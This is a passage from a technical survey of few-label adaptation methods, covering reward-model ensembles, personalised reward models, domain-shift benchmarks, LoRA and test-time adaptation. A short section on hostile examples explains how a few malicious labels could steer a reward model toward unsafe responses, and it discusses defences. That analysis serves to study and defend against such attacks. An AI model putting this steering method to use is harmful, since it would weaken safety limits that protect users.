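| GRM-Gemma2-2B | 88.4 | 87.1 | 86.5 | 88.5 | 89.7 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 94.0 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 94.7 | 95.0 |

The claim holds for the 8B model, by a small margin. For the stronger 2B model, HyRe scores 1.9 points below the original with one label, 0.1 points above it with five, which is practically a tie, and 1.3 points above it with ten. The weaker 2B model improves from the first label, but even with ten it scores below the stronger model's original score.

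With five labels for each of RewardBench's 27 datasets, HyRe uses 135 labels. It also gets a separate weighting for each dataset, while the original model uses one set of scores for all of them and no labels. With these advantages and ten labels per dataset, the 8B model nearly matches the best 70B model in the comparison, which scored 95.1 per cent. The comparison models date from 2024.

The gains are uneven. With ten labels, the stronger 2B model improves on the original by 3.4 points on ordinary chat and 2.3 on reasoning, but it is 2.5 points worse on hard chat comparisons, many of which are adversarial. The weaker 2B model also stays below its original score on hard chat, and extra labels don't help it there. Training the heads seems to have removed some of both models' ability, which reweighting could not restore.

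### Helpful or harmless

The Anthropic HH data, in which people judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, allow a comparison with fine-tuning.

| Reward model | Accuracy on helpfulness | Accuracy on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.0% | 52.2% |
| Equal weights | 66.3% | 50.9% |
| HyRe, adapted to helpfulness | 68.4% | 51.2% |
| HyRe, adapted to harmlessness | 64.2% | 57.7% |
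| Fine-tuned on helpfulness | 73.0% | 32.6% |
| Fine-tuned on harmlessness | 32.1% | 73.3% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that HyRe keeps or slightly improves its performance on the criterion it was not adapted to, but this is true only when it is adapted to helpfulness. Adapting it to harmlessness lowers its helpfulness performance by 2.1 points compared with equal weights, and by 3.8 points compared with the original model. These losses are tiny compared with those from fine-tuning, which lowers accuracy on the other criterion to far below chance.

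HyRe also improves on the original model less than fine-tuning does, about a quarter as much on harmlessness and about a tenth as much on helpfulness. Fine-tuning used the full training sets, so this comparison does not show which method would do better if both used the same small number of labels.

Reversing the scores of a model that is right 32.6 per cent of the time would make it right 67.4 per cent of the time. HyRe cannot reverse a model's scores because its weights are never negative. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) allowed negative weights in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*. They combined a model that answers questions about pictures with an artificial reward model whose accuracy they could adjust, and fitted the weights on 200 labelled questions. When the reward model was right less than about 40 per cent of the time, roughly the level of guessing, its fitted weight became negative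 and the combination improved.

Negative weights would be dangerous with only five labels. Among 100 heads that are each right 70 per cent of the time, about 16 would get most of the five labels wrong by chance, and a method that gave those heads negative weights would reverse good predictions.

### Prompting and choosing summaries

The simplest alternative is to put labelled examples in a chatbot's prompt and ask it to judge the next pair. Lee and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini on two RewardBench datasets. On the first, which contains questions that a chatbot should decline, ten examples raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 44.4 to 64.7 per cent, while HyRe raised the 8B reward model's from 58.6 to 71.3. Prompting produced the larger gain, although HyRe was still more accurate. On the second dataset, refusals, prompting gained 2.8 points and HyRe gained 6.3.

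The comparison varies both the adaptation method and the starting model, since HyRe started from a specialised reward model and GPT-4o-mini is a general chatbot. It still suggests that prompting can be erratic, as Llama-3.1-8B scored 82.4 per cent on refusals with one example, 44.4 per cent with 20 and 79.0 per cent with 40. Both chatbots are old, so newer ones may make better use of long prompts.

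Lee and colleagues also checked whether better scores lead to better text. They used the ensemble to pick one of several summaries that people had already rated. Choosing at random would give a win rate of 50 per cent.

| Labels | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | 61.4% |
| 1 | 60.0% |
| 2 | 61.7% |
| 4 | 62.4% |
| 8 | 63.1% |
| 16 | 63.5% |

One label again made the result worse, and sixteen labels improved it by 2.1 points. With more than 4,000 comparisons, these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. However, most of the benefit over random choice comes from the reward model itself.

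### Reversing a user's labels

Many personalised reward models also read a user's earlier choices as part of the input, but their developers train them to do so. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested whether such models follow the labels on those choices. The test had four steps:

1. Find a case where the model uses four earlier comparisons to correctly predict which of two new responses a user prefers.
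2. Swap the words "chosen" and "rejected" in some of the earlier comparisons, leaving the responses unchanged.
3. Keep the altered history only if every simulated user who fits it would make the opposite choice in the new case.
4. See whether the model's prediction changes.

A model that understood the labels would change its prediction every time. On average, the in-context models changed only 14.05 per cent of their correct predictions.

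The models did use the examples. On a dataset with two kinds of user, adding the examples raised one model's accuracy on its training data from 48 to 97 per cent, but its accuracy on the test data was only 53 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models learned shortcuts, such as recognising which questions appear in a user's history. This resembles how a network told stars from moons by their location, except that here ordinary held-out accuracy reveals the problem.

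Telling the model to pay attention to the labels did not reliably help. It raised the share of changed predictions from 6.8 to 9.0 per cent on the dataset with two kinds of user, but lowered it from 20.8 to 8.2 per cent on one with four.

These models had only 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, and larger ones may use labels better. Still, other work suggests that giving a model more information about a user does not always improve its predictions. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), adding user profiles lowered a 3B reward model's accuracy on lifestyle questions from 71.2 to 68.6 per cent, but raised an 8B model's from 57.5 to 60.3 per cent.

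Another approach turns a user's history into a written description. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) has a language model reason about the user's past choices, write a persona from them and use it to guide later judgements. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) used this method to choose among 64 candidate texts for users of Amazon, Yelp and Google. The method captured only 1 to 2 per cent of the possible improvement, and a judge without the persona did no worse.

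### Learned reward bases

Reward factorisation is closer to HyRe. It represents user u's reward for a response y to a prompt x as

r_u(x, y) = Σ w_{u,k} φ_k(x, y),

where the φ_k are reward functions shared by all users, called bases, and the weights w_{u,k} belong to one user. *LoRe* (2025) learns the bases and the training users' weights together, from data that record who made each choice. For a new user, it freezes the bases and fits only the weights.

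HyRe's heads play the same role as LoRe's bases, but they differ from one another because of their random priors. LoRe's bases differ in ways that helped explain disagreements between the training users, which should make them more relevant to new users, provided the developer has data labelled by user.

Fitting weights to a handful of choices is unreliable, so Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, estimate the uncertainty as well. Their method, variational reward factorisation (VRF), handles a new user as follows:

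1. An encoder turns each of the user's labelled pairs into a bell curve in a space of preferences. A narrow curve means that the pair is informative.
2. The program multiplies the curves together, which gives narrow ones more influence. A curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 and another with mean −1 and standard deviation 1 combine into one with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.45.
3. Each basis has its own bell curve in the same space. The program measures the squared distance d_k² from the user's curve to each one, and sets the weights in proportion to exp(−d_k²/τ).
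4. The weighted sum of the bases scores new responses.

Step 3 has the same exponential form as HyRe's update but uses distances instead of errors. It replaces a fitting procedure, so VRF needs no gradient steps for a new user.

During training, VRF also makes its predictions less confident when the bases disagree. Suppose there are two equally weighted bases, and one scores a response 4 points above the alternative while the other scores the two equally. The average lead is 2, which would normally give a preference probability of 88 per cent. The variance between the bases is 4, so VRF divides the lead by √(1 + 4π/8), or about 1.6, which lowers the probability to 78 per cent. On PRISM, a dataset of real people's conversations with chatbots, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies was 2.7 percentage points for VRF, compared with 8.4 for a shared reward model.

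### A starting point that adapts quickly

Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), which Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, introduced, also combines shared bases, but it learns where each new user's weights should start. Training repeats a rehearsal of adaptation:

1. Start a training user at the shared weights w₀.
2. Take one gradient step on a tenth of that user's choices, giving personal weights w_u = w₀ − α∇L(w₀), where L is the loss on those choices and α the step size.
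3. Measure the loss of w_u on the user's remaining choices.
4. Change w₀ and the bases to reduce that later loss.

The starting point is chosen for how well it works after a step of adaptation, so it may not be the one that works best without adaptation. MRM also gives users with high losses more influence in step 4, so that training does not serve only the majority whose preferences are easy to fit.

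Removing this rehearsal and training each user's weights separately lowered accuracy for new PRISM users from 64.9 to 63.1 per cent. Removing the emphasis on difficult users lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. Using more than two bases hardly helped.

Cai and colleagues also report that, among users seen in training, MRM's accuracy was 37.9 per cent for the worst-served tenth, 43.4 for the worst fifth and 52.8 for the worst half. These figures are weak evidence that some users are harder to serve than others, because small test sets can produce the same pattern by chance. If every user had a true accuracy of 65 per cent and nine test pairs, roughly the number in Lee, Kweon and colleagues' version of PRISM, chance alone would produce figures of about 37, 42 and 53 per cent. Chance could therefore also explain the accuracies below 50 per cent, which would otherwise suggest that the model had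 learned the opposite of what some users wanted.

### Fast weights

Wang and colleagues responded to the label-reversal problem with P-TTT, released in September 2026. It stores each user's preferences in fast weights, which are a small part of the network that changes for each user while the rest stays fixed. For each labelled pair, the model reads both responses and records its internal activity at the last token of each, k⁺ for the chosen response and k⁻ for the rejected one. It then changes a weight matrix W by

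W_i = W_{i−1} + ηv(k_i⁺)ᵀ − ηv(k_i⁻)ᵀ.

The vector v comes from the part of the network that outputs the reward, and η sets the size of the change. When the model scores a new response, it applies the changed matrix at the last token. This raises the reward for responses whose activations resemble those of the chosen responses and lowers it for responses whose activations resemble those of the rejected ones.

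As a simplified example, suppose the chosen response has activity (1, 0), the rejected one has (0, 1), and the scale of the change is 1. A new response with activity (0.9, 0.1) gains 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points and another with (0.2, 0.8) loses 0.6, so the first response's lead over the second grows by 1.4. Reversing the label shrinks the lead by 1.4 instead. Wang and colleagues prove that this exact reversal holds for a single network block when all the labels are swapped.

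Reversing the label does not necessarily reverse the prediction. If the shared weights already favour the former response by 2 points, its lead is 3.4 with the original label and 0.6 with the reversed one, so the model prefers it in both cases. In the experiment, P-TTT changed 77.81 per cent of its correct predictions, compared with 14.05 per cent for in-context models.

The update needs no backward pass through the network at test time. P-TTT scored batches 6 to 10 times as fast as fine-tuning the model for each user. It was also 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as the in-context models, which have to process the user's history again with every response.

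The table gives accuracy in per cent for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, with four labelled pairs per user.

| Method | Two kinds of user | Four kinds of user | Mixtures of reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward model | 49.9 | 58.4 | 48.8 |
| Examples in the context | 53.3 | 60.5 | 51.1 |
| MRM | 69.6 | 59.4 | 58.2 |
| P-TTT | 75.4 | 64.0 | 61.3 |

P-TTT does best in every comparison, but all the users are simulated. In the first column, one kind of user always prefers the more helpful response and the other always prefers the more honest one. Both kinds appear in training, so the task is closer to identifying which of the two kinds a user is than to learning a new user's preferences.

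### When the users are real

MRM and VRF have also been tested on the preferences of real annotators, in PRISM and in Reddit TLDR, where people chose between two summaries of a post. Cai and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. The table shows percentage accuracy for users who were not in the training data.

| Method | PRISM | Reddit TLDR |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward model | 64.2 | 67.8 |
| LoRe | 63.1 | 68.6 |
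| SynthesizeMe, fine-tuned | 64.5 | 68.0 |
| MRM | 64.9 | 69.0 |
| MRM with a newer base model | 65.2 | 69.6 |

The last row is the main result, but it uses a newer pretrained reward model than the comparison methods. When MRM uses the same pretrained model as those methods, it scores 0.7 points higher than the shared reward model on PRISM and 1.2 points higher on Reddit TLDR. LoRe does worse than the shared model on PRISM, where each person supplied few conversations.

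Lee, Kweon and colleagues report somewhat larger gains with a smaller language model. VRF raised accuracy for new users from 60.2 to 61.6 per cent on PRISM and from 60.4 to 62.4 on Reddit TLDR. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) reports that, with fewer than ten answers per user, its method improved a measure of ranking accuracy by 10 to 15 per cent over a shared model. But when Lee, Kweon and colleagues tested the same method on simulated users, it scored 81.1 per cent for new users, well below the shared model's 90.5.

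Personalisation has improved predictions about real people, but usually by only one or two points. It is unclear how much more improvement is possible, because some of the remaining errors must come from people's own inconsistency.

Even a small gain from a personalised method may come from better-trained bases rather than knowledge of the user. Lee, Kweon and colleagues found that VRF's lead over its closest competitor on PRISM was largest, at 1.9 points, when it had one labelled pair per user. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) includes a useful control that scores each user's choices with weights fitted to someone else. Only the advantage of the user's own weights over these counts as personalisation. HyRe's results on the Anthropic data allow the same check. On harmlessness, weights adapted to harmlessness beat those adapted to helpfulness by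 6.4 points, so the adaptation did carry information about the target.

Better predictions matter only if they lead to responses that users prefer. Lee, Kweon and colleagues found that VRF beat the other methods at choosing among eight responses, but GPT-5.1 judged the choices using a profile of each user. Cai and colleagues did not test generated text.

### Simulated users can favour a method

Researchers often simulate users because real people provide few labels. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025), for example, uses eight public reward models as stand-ins for people. PersonalLLM, the source of the mixtures in the P-TTT table, represents each user as a weighted sum of ten reward models. Reward factorisation assumes exactly this structure, so the benchmark suits it unusually well. For new users, VRF gained 4.6 points on the most diverse version of PersonalLLM,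 compared with 1.4 on PRISM.

Results on benchmarks with the same name may not be comparable either. A shared reward model scored 90.5 per cent for new users in Lee, Kweon and colleagues' version of PersonalLLM and 48.8 per cent overall in Wang and colleagues' version. Lee, Kweon and colleagues paired each prompt's best response with its worst, so most users probably agreed on which was better. The chance-level score in Wang and colleagues' version suggests that its pairs divided users much more evenly.

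### What each method needs

No published study seems to compare HyRe directly with these personalised reward models. The papers on P-TTT, MRM and VRF do not test HyRe, and Lee and colleagues compared HyRe only with fine-tuning, prompting and other ways of combining an ensemble. The methods also start from different information.

| Method | Training data grouped by user? | Labels per new user in the main tests | Work for each new user |
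|---|---|---|---|
| HyRe | no | 1 to 10 on RewardBench | one pass over the labelled pairs |
| VRF | yes | about 10 on PRISM, 50 on Reddit TLDR | one pass, plus 0.6 milliseconds |
| MRM | yes | about three conversations on PRISM, 50 pairs on Reddit TLDR | one pass and one gradient step on two weights |
| P-TTT | yes | 4 | one pass that also changes the fast weights |

HyRe's clearest advantage, shown in the second column, is that developers can use it with anonymous preference data. The other methods need data that identify users to be trained as their designers intended. If the data do identify users, developers have little reason to ignore that information, and a fair test would give every method the same base model and the same few labels from real people.

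A single user would hardly notice the differences in speed between methods. Those that fit weights by repeated gradient steps took 83 to 114 milliseconds per user in Lee, Kweon and colleagues' tests. For a million users, that adds up to more than a day, compared with ten minutes for VRF. Both figures leave out the time the language model takes to read the labelled pairs.

### Hostile examples

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that hostile labels could steer HyRe towards harmful responses, but they did not test such an attack. It might take only a few labels. Suppose 99 of 100 heads always prefer the safe response and one always prefers the unsafe one. If an attacker labels five pairs in favour of the unsafe response, HyRe's weighting rule raises that head's weight from 1 to 60 per cent. After ten pairs, it is above 99 per cent. The head that failed every pair about refusing offensive requests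 shows that such outliers exist, but real heads rarely divide so neatly, so the shift would usually be slower.

P-TTT's success in the label-reversal test has the same drawback, because a model that follows a user's labels closely will also follow malicious ones. Cai and colleagues note that MRM enforces no safety limits, and that a reward model learned from narrow feedback is easier for a chatbot to exploit. Personal weights can also reveal a user's values and habits, and may reinforce existing biases.

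Lee and colleagues suggest filtering the labelled examples for known harmful content, restricting the kinds of feedback users can give, and recording examples and weights for later inspection. Cai and colleagues propose a shared safety model that can block unsafe responses regardless of the personal reward. With HyRe, a developer could also remove heads that fail a safety test before release. Limited coverage would then be a safeguard, because labels cannot restore a preference that no remaining head has.

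## Using a few labels after the data distribution changes

A classifier that detects tumours in tissue slides from one hospital may fail at another because the slides look different there. A few labels from the new hospital could show which heads of an ensemble still work, just as preference pairs do for a user, although these labels record facts rather than tastes. Lee and colleagues tested HyRe on five datasets with shifts of this kind and on three tabular datasets. Reweighting the heads helped on one of the five, made practically no difference on the other four, and gave small gains on the tabular data.

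### New hospitals, places and people

The five datasets come from *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark assembled from real applications. The table gives a standard model's scores in per cent. The scores are accuracies except for iWildCam, where the F1 score is averaged over species so that rare animals count as much as common ones.

| Dataset | Task | What the test measures | Without the shift | With the shift |
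|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | find tumours in tissue slides | a new hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| iWildCam | name the animal in a wildlife picture | new camera locations | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| FMoW | classify land use in satellite pictures | later years, worst world region | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Amazon | predict a review's star rating | new reviewers, worst tenth | 71.9 | 53.8 |
| CivilComments | detect toxic comments | worst demographic group | 92.2 | 56.0 |

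The meaning of "without the shift" varies by row. For Amazon and CivilComments it is the average over everyone, while for Camelyon17 and iWildCam it is the score on held-out data from the training hospitals or cameras. The FMoW comparison is the cleanest because both models were tested on the same kind of pictures, so harder pictures cannot explain the 16-point gap. The better model had trained partly on data from the test period.

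*Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) reports that the three training hospitals in Camelyon17 use the same type of scanner and the test hospital uses a different one. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work that points to slide staining as the main difference between hospitals. Either change affects nearly every slide from the test hospital in a similar way.

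### Where reweighting helped

With equal weights, the ensemble scored 71.5 per cent at the new hospital, and HyRe raised this to 75.2. The standard deviations across training runs were 3.4 and 5.3 points, so the gain is about as large as the typical difference between two runs. If each figure averages ten independent runs, the standard error of the difference is about 2 points. With three runs, it would be 3.6. Comparing each ensemble with itself before and after reweighting would be more sensitive, because the variation between training runs would cancel out.

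LISA, which blends training images to make a model less dependent on their origin, did about as well, scoring 77.1 per cent without any labels from the new hospital. However, it requires a record of which hospital each training image came from.

The three tabular datasets are the regression tasks from the earlier comparison of ensemble designs, where the test set was the most extreme 10 per cent of inputs. HyRe lowered the error for all three designs on every task, by 4 to 6 per cent in predicting the energy use of buildings, about 1 per cent or less for the output of a power plant, and less than half a per cent for a robot arm.

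HyRe's temperature may be one reason for the small gains. With squared error, the losses are tiny when predictions are fairly good. If one head has a typical error of 0.30 and another 0.27, their total losses over 32 labels, HyRe's default, are 2.9 and 2.3, so the better head gets only 1.7 times the other's weight.

### Four datasets without a gain

The remaining results show almost no effect. The last column gives the score of DFR (deep feature reweighting) on the two datasets where the comparison includes it. DFR retrains only the last layer of a network.

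| Dataset | Standard model | Equal weights | HyRe | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 56.0 | 58.1 | 58.1 | 72.5 |
| Amazon | 53.8 | 54.2 | 54.2 | – |
| FMoW | 31.3 | 32.8 | 32.8 | 42.8 |
| iWildCam | 30.8 | 30.9 | 31.0 | – |

Lee and colleagues give two explanations. In their discussion, they suggest that these shifts are structural and do not reflect a disagreement about preferences, so the heads may be unable to produce the right behaviour (a lack of coverage). In an appendix, they suggest instead that some natural shifts leave a task no more underspecified than it was on the training distribution. The heads would then differ only by noise, and averaging them would already be the right policy.

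Some evidence supports the appendix. Koh and colleagues found that scores varied between training runs about as much on familiar data as on shifted data. They suggest that training on several domains, and choosing settings on a separate shifted dataset, may leave less of the behaviour undetermined. Of the five datasets, Camelyon17, where HyRe did help, had the largest spread on shifted data, at 6.4 points, while the others ranged from 0.8 to 3.6.

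The DFR results favour the coverage explanation. On FMoW, a different last layer scored 10 points higher than HyRe, so the features of such networks contain useful information that none of HyRe's weightings used. The comparison is uneven, because DFR uses domain labels and usually many more labelled examples. But it suggests that a much better predictor was attainable and that the ensemble did not contain it.

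The distinction between preferences and structure is less convincing. HyRe seems to help with a new scanner, which has no more to do with preferences than a new camera location does. The number of sources in each test set fits the results better. Camelyon17's test images all come from one hospital, while the other test sets mix many sources. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) lists 48 camera locations in the iWildCam test set and 1,334 reviewers in the Amazon one. HyRe has to use one set of weights for all the locations or reviewers in a test set, whereas it had separate weights for each RewardBench dataset. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021), which adapts models without labels, also reports gains on Camelyon17 and none on FMoW, and concludes that its methods work when the shift is systematic.

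Several fairly cheap experiments would help to decide between these explanations:

- **Find the best weights using all the test labels.** Lee and colleagues did this for reward models. If the best weights hardly beat equal weights on FMoW, no number of labels would make reweighting work there. If they are clearly better, the fault lies with the choice of labels, the loss or the temperature.
- **Measure how often the heads disagree on familiar and on shifted data.** Similar rates would support the appendix.
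- **Fit separate weights for each reviewer, camera or region.** Amazon is the most interesting case, because two reviewers with the same opinion of a product may give it different numbers of stars. That is close to a difference in preferences, so if HyRe is good at resolving those, separate weights should help the worst-served reviewers.
- **Choose the weights by accuracy on the worst group.** HyRe counts all errors equally, while CivilComments scores the worst group. If a group appears in 3 per cent of comments, 32 random labels will include about one of them.

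### Retraining the last layer

The last layer of a classifier turns the backbone's features into an answer, usually with one weight per feature for each class. A developer who retrains only this layer can learn predictors that no mixture of existing heads can produce, but has to estimate hundreds or thousands of weights. Retraining leaves the features unchanged, but the old decision rule is lost unless the developer keeps a copy.

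Koyun (2026), in *PRISM*, tested how few labels this takes with large pretrained models. Koyun froze eight image models, seven of them trained on pathology images, and fitted a new last layer for each of six tasks with between 1 and 100 per cent of the labels. On a task with two kinds of colorectal polyp, every model put more than 99 per cent of the test images in the same class when given 1 per cent of the labels, which was 18. Even with 184 labels, no model reached an average F1 score of 0.5 over the two classes. These results may overstate the difficulty, because Koyun used the same penalty on large weights whether there were 7 training images or 262,144, and a penalty suited to small datasets might have avoided some of the failures.

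Koyun also trained last layers on images from one Camelyon17 hospital and tested them on images from another, for all 20 ordered pairs of hospitals, without any labels from the second. Performance was measured by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a random tumour image a higher score than a random normal one. With 14,000 training images, the average AUROC ranged from 0.885 for CLIP, a general-purpose model, to 0.996 for Virchow2, a pathology model. A better backbone can therefore remove most of the difficulty that HyRe was meant to address on this dataset. But AUROC is not comparable with HyRe's accuracy of 75.2 per cent, because it does not depend on the threshold used to separate tumour from normal tissue. That threshold can still be wrong at a new hospital, and a few labels would help to correct it.

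### Fine-tuning all or part of the network

Full fine-tuning changes every weight. It can create new features and new uses for old ones, but it can also damage anything the model had learned, as in the helpfulness and harmlessness experiment.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, limits the change. It freezes each chosen weight matrix W and adds the product of two narrow matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r)·BA.

Here r is the rank and α scales the change. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W contains 16.8 million numbers. With r = 8, A and B together contain 65,536, or 0.4 per cent as many. The model may do worse on other tasks while the adapter is attached, but removing the adapter restores the original model exactly.

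*Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (2026) found that full fine-tuning changed the features in the deepest layers considerably more than LoRA did, while both largely preserved those in the first layer. Many tasks seem to need little change. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), the smallest adapter was a single trained vector per layer, added to the model's internal activity in the same way for every input. Averaged over 18 models, it scored 74.6 per cent, compared with 74.5 for rank-8 LoRA and 62.0 for the unadapted models. This suggests that the models already had most of the ability and that training mainly brought it out.

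The best learning rate for these vectors varied by a factor of 1,000 between models and tasks, compared with a factor of 50 for LoRA. Finding that rate usually requires extra labelled data, so a method advertised as needing a handful of labels may need many more to choose its settings.

The choice of starting checkpoint also matters. In *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* (2026), a classifier fine-tuned on the Camelyon17 training hospitals reached its lowest loss on data from those hospitals after eight passes through the training data, but its lowest loss at the new hospital after one. *When pre-training hurts LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) trained a network on handwritten letters for between 2 and 100 passes, then used LoRA to adapt it to letters rotated by 25 degrees and blurred with noise. Late checkpoints were still good at the original letters, but they adapted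 more slowly and ended up less accurate on the altered ones. A developer who expects to adapt a model later may therefore do better to stop the original training early.

### When fine-tuning overtakes reweighting

Lee and colleagues compared HyRe with fine-tuning on 4, 8, 16 and 32 labelled images from the new Camelyon17 hospital. HyRe was more accurate with 4 and 8 labels, but fine-tuning overtook it as the number grew. The same happened on an artificial task with five input variables, where the training data covered only a sixteenth of the test region.

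A simple formula shows why the curves cross. Suppose a method's error with n labels is

b + v/n.

The term b is the error that would remain with unlimited labels, and v measures how strongly the result depends on which examples the developer labeled. Reweighting has a low v but a high b, because it can only mix existing heads. Fine-tuning has a low b and a high v. The two methods have equal error when n is the difference in v divided by the difference in b. The following invented numbers show the same pattern.

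| Labels | Reweighting (b = 24%, v = 20%) | Fine-tuning (b = 18%, v = 92%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29.0% | 41.0% |
| 8 | 26.5% | 29.5% |
| 16 | 25.3% | 23.8% |
| 32 | 24.6% | 20.9% |

In this example the crossover comes at 72/6 = 12 labels.

Statistical theory gives a rough idea of how much v can vary. In ordinary linear regression, v is proportional to the number of weights fitted, which is 1,000 for a last layer with 1,000 features. For combining K fixed predictors, the corresponding number grows only with ln K, which is 4.6 for 100 heads. By the regression rule, fine-tuning millions of weights should need millions of labels. It needs far fewer in practice because it starts from a good model and takes few steps, so most of the possible changes to the weights never happen.

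The crossover makes the Camelyon17 result look weaker, because fine-tuning had already overtaken HyRe at 32 labels, the number HyRe uses by default. HyRe is still faster and leaves the network unchanged, which matters if, for instance, a regulator has approved a medical model in its current form.

A developer also has difficulty finding out which side of the crossover a new task is on. If the developer used all 16 available labels to check a finished model, a measured accuracy of 75 per cent would have a standard error of 11 points, and no labels would be left for adaptation. The developer has to base the choice on experience with similar tasks.

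### Training a language model on each task

ARC puzzles show how much a few labels can achieve when they contain no errors and all follow one rule. Each puzzle shows between two and seven pairs of coloured grids, in which the second grid results from applying a hidden rule to the first. The solver then has to apply the rule to a new grid. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, trained a separate LoRA adapter for every puzzle:

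1. Hide the answer to one of the solved pairs and put the other pairs in the prompt, which turns the hidden pair into a practice question. Do this for each pair in turn.
2. Make more practice questions by reordering the pairs and by rotating, reflecting or recolouring the grids, up to a limit of 250.
3. Train the adapter briefly on these questions.
4. Solve several transformed versions of the real question, undo the transformations and take a vote.

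Three solved pairs give three choices of practice question, and the remaining two pairs can be put in two orders, which makes six questions. Rotations and reflections multiply this by eight, to 48.

This procedure raised the share of public evaluation puzzles that a model with 8 billion parameters solved from 18.3 to 47.1 per cent, partly because of the voting in step 4. The model had also been trained on many artificial puzzles beforehand, so it had much more than the demonstrations to learn from. In tests with a smaller model on 80 puzzles, leaving out the transformations cut the number of solved puzzles by 55 per cent, and training on each pair separately, instead of on practice questions, cut it by 38 per cent. The researchers chose their settings on the same 80 puzzles, which may make the method look slightly better than it is. OpenAI's o3, a large reasoning model, scored 82.8 per cent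 in the same comparison without this procedure.

A second experiment compared different ways of using the same ten labelled examples per task on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 language and reasoning tasks.

| Use of the ten examples | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 40.9% |
| In the prompt only | 50.5% |
| Training on each example separately | 51.5% |
| Training on practice questions made from them | 57.8% |

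Plain fine-tuning barely improved on prompting. Training on the practice questions worked much better because it teaches the model to infer a rule from a prompt, which it has to do at test time. Compared with prompting, 12 tasks gained at least 2 points and two lost at least that much. Accuracy at evaluating logical expressions fell from 85.7 to 80.4 per cent, so even an adapter made for one task can make the model worse at that task.

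Whether tasks should share an adapter depends on how easily the model can tell them apart. Sharing reduced the number of solved ARC puzzles by 24 per cent, probably because the puzzles look alike and their rules interfere with each other. On BIG-Bench Hard, where each task comes with written instructions, sharing raised the average score.

Per-task training became the dominant approach among language-model entries in the 2024 ARC competition, according to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024). Later systems kept this basic design. *Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025) trains a rank-32 adapter for 64 steps, which takes 51 seconds per puzzle on a consumer graphics card, and *ARCANA* (2026) trains a rank-8 adapter for 50 steps.

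Much of the benefit of adaptation on ARC comes from knowing that a puzzle's rule still holds when the puzzle is rotated or recoloured, which lets a program turn three examples into dozens. Rotating a tissue image provides no information about how a new scanner renders colour. To get a similar benefit at a new hospital, a developer would need to know which changes in a slide's appearance don't affect the diagnosis, and use those changes to create practice examples.

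## Adapting to unlabelled test data

A deployed model constantly receives inputs from the target distribution, but labels for them cost money and may arrive too late. Many methods therefore adapt a model using the inputs alone. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classes this as a form of test-time learning, in which information from the test data changes the model's state. DivDis also used unlabelled target inputs, but it did so before deployment and still needed a few labels to choose a head. Without any labels, a method needs another way to judge which changes improve the model, and it usually uses the model's own confidence.

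### Recomputing the normalisation statistics

The simplest method leaves every trained weight alone. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each internal feature x:

y = γ(x − μ)/σ + β.

Here μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are trained weights. A trained network normally uses the μ and σ of its training data. To adapt it, a developer replaces them with those of the current batch of test images.

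Suppose a feature had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 in training, and a low-contrast camera halves both. An image with a value of 7 is then one standard deviation above the camera's mean. Normalizing it with the training statistics gives (7 − 10)/4 = −0.75, whereas using the camera's statistics gives (7 − 5)/2 = 1, which is what the later layers received for comparable images in training.

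In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) tested this on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs with 15 kinds of artificial corruption at five levels of severity. Recomputing the statistics raised average accuracy from 73.5 to 85.6 per cent.

The method needs large, mixed batches. If a feature has one value per image, its mean over four images is typically off by half a standard deviation, compared with a sixteenth for 256 images. If a batch contains only camels, subtracting its mean removes whatever the camels have in common, which may be what the network uses to recognise them. Networks that use layer or group normalisation avoid both problems because they compute the statistics within each image, but they have no stored statistics for the method to replace.

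### Entropy minimisation

Tent, a method from 2021, goes one step further and also changes γ and β. For each batch of B images, it works as follows:

1. Recompute the normalisation statistics and predict a probability p(c|x) for every class c.
2. Measure the average entropy of the predictions, L = −(1/B) Σ_i Σ_c p(c|x_i) ln p(c|x_i).
3. Take one gradient step on γ and β to reduce L, leaving all other weights unchanged.
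4. Keep the new γ and β for the next batch.

The entropy of a prediction is zero if the model is certain and highest if all classes are equally likely, so minimizing it, as Tent does, makes the model more confident.

It is not obvious why this should make the model more accurate. With two classes, let z be the model's score for an image and p = σ(z) the probability of "cow". The entropy changes with the score at the rate

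dH/dz = −z·p(1 − p).

Reducing the entropy therefore makes positive scores more positive and negative scores more negative. Labels change only because all images share γ and β, so an update that makes the model more confident about the clear cases can move a doubtful one across the decision boundary. This helps if the model is right about most of the clear cases.

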